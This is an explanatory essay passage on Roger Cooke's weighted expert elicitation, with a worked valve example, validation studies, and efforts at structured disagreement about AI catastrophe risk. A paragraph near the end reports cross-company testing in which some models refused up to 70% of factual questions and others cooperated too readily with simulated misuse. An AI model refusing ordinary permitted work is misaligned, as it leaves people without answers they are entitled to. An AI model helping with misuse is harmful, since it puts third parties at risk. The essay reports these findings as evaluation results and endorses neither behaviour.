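Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a form of expert elicitation that gives more weight to experts who know the limits of their knowledge. Each expert answers the questions of interest and also "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value 50% of the time, and below the high value 95% of the time.

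The calibration score measures how far an expert's record is from those shares. If *N* is the number of seed questions, *s*<sub>i</sub> the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals and *p*<sub>i</sub> the share that should have, the method calculates:

2*N* × sum of [*s*<sub>i</sub> × ln(*s*<sub>i</sub> / *p*<sub>i</sub>)]

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A second score, for information, is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

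Suppose three engineers answer 20 seed questions, then estimate how many of 1,000 new valves will stick in their first year. The second column shows how many of the true answers fell in each interval, from lowest to highest. A perfect record would be 1, 9, 9, 1.

| Expert | Seed answers | Calibration | Information | Weight | Valves: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 61% | 10, 40, 100 |
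| Ben | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1 | 39% | 20, 60, 140 |
| Carl | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0% | 1, 2, 3 |

Carl is overconfident. Half of the true answers fell outside his ranges, when only a tenth should have. His narrow ranges give him an information score three times as high as the others', but that cannot make up for his poor calibration.

To combine the answers, the method spreads each expert's probability evenly between the stated values (here, over a total range of 0 to 150) and takes a weighted average.

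| Combination | Low | Middle | High | Chance that 10 or fewer stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 31 | 128 | 34% |
| Cooke's weights | 11 | 50 | 131 | 4% |

With equal weights, Carl's answer gives the group's combined estimate a one in three chance of hardly any trouble. Removing him raises the middle estimate by more than half. It also slightly narrows the combined range, because his answer was so far from the others. If he had said 48, 50 and 52, removing him would have slightly widened the range.

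Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used the method with 22 ice-sheet experts in a 2019 study. The experts' combined estimate was that melting ice sheets would add 51 centimetres to sea level if the world warmed by 5°C by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. The IPCC's 2007 range had left out rapid changes in the ice sheets.

Validation studies favour the method, but not overwhelmingly. Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, using most of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Cooke's weights scored better than equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights were somewhat better calibrated on the test questions. Robert Clemen, who was more sceptical, found in an earlier check that Cooke's weights scored better in 9 of 14 studies, and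 a result at least that good would happen by chance about 21% of the time.

All of these tests compare one set of seed questions with another, so they cannot show that someone who estimates last year's ice loss well will also be good at estimating the chance of a collapse that nobody has seen. This limitation matters less when the seed questions closely resemble the real one, as they could for valves. It is serious for AI catastrophe, because researchers could not tell from forecasters' records on short-term questions whose long-term estimates to trust. Seed questions can still identify someone like Carl, whose ranges are too narrow even on familiar ground.

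### How the procedures go wrong

A panel that reports only its consensus can hide its members' doubts. Before the cooling hearings, the AEC's independent committee on reactor safety refused to let its members testify. Siess (1972), in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, told the AEC's chairman that the committee would give the public only written reports that represented a consensus. When the critics sent written questions, the committee answered that some parts of the analysis were not yet proven cautious enough, but that reactors could run "without undue risk". Outsiders could not tell how many of its 15 members were worried, or how much. Cooke's method avoids this because organisers can publish every expert's answers, with or without names, beside the combined answer.

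Procedures with two sides can have the opposite fault, false balance, if they give a small minority equal time. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, who then ran the Environmental Protection Agency, proposed a public "red team, blue team" exercise in which critics of climate science would debate its defenders, but White House staff blocked it.

Sponsors can also influence an assessment's findings by choosing its questions. The AEC excluded the causes and probability of a pipe break from the cooling hearings. Its staff argued that the rule concerned how equipment should perform once an accident had begun, and that critics could raise the other subjects elsewhere. That was defensible for an engineering standard, but the public could not use the 22,000 pages of testimony to judge how likely an accident was. Danish citizens' panels reduce this problem by writing their own questions, although a sponsor still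 picks the subject.

### What has been tried on AI

The AI forecasters' 2023 collaboration remains the fullest attempt at structured disagreement about AI catastrophe. In November 2025, members of the group behind *AI 2027* published a joint article with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology that will spread slowly. The two sides agreed on more than readers might have expected, including that a truly general AI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. They still disagreed about whether it would arrive soon, and in the article neither side committed to a test that would settle this.

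Rival companies have also checked each other. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Both companies published results that embarrassed them slightly. But each chose its own tests, and neither tried to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

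In a 2025 expert elicitation, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most of the experts had not expected AI to do that before 2030, but further testing showed that a model had already done it, which made 1.5% the relevant estimate. That most of them misjudged the timing is also a reason for caution about the 1.5%.

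The closest equivalent to the IPCC is the *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025 and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries and several international organisations. It reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. This summary shows the disagreement, but a reader cannot tell how many experts held each view or what probability they meant by "modest".

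Members of the public have had a smaller part. Stanford researchers, working with companies including Meta, ran a forum on AI agents for about 500 people in the United States and India. Participants mostly accepted agents for low-risk tasks and wanted safeguards, such as human approval, for medical or financial ones. The forum was about how agents should behave, so its results are little help in deciding whether companies should build more powerful ones.

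Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend more structured disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, such as workshops for opponents, joint attempts to break a system's safeguards, and tests that both fields design. They want the two fields to work together on particular problems but doubt that merging them would be possible or even desirable, because separate groups can pursue different ideas. The monarch research supports this aim, since its designers never had to agree about farming. Nobody has yet held a science court on AI, and Cooke's weights have rarely been used there. Both methods would be easier to apply to a narrow question, such as how much a particular model helps a novice with laboratory work, than to the chance of human extinction.
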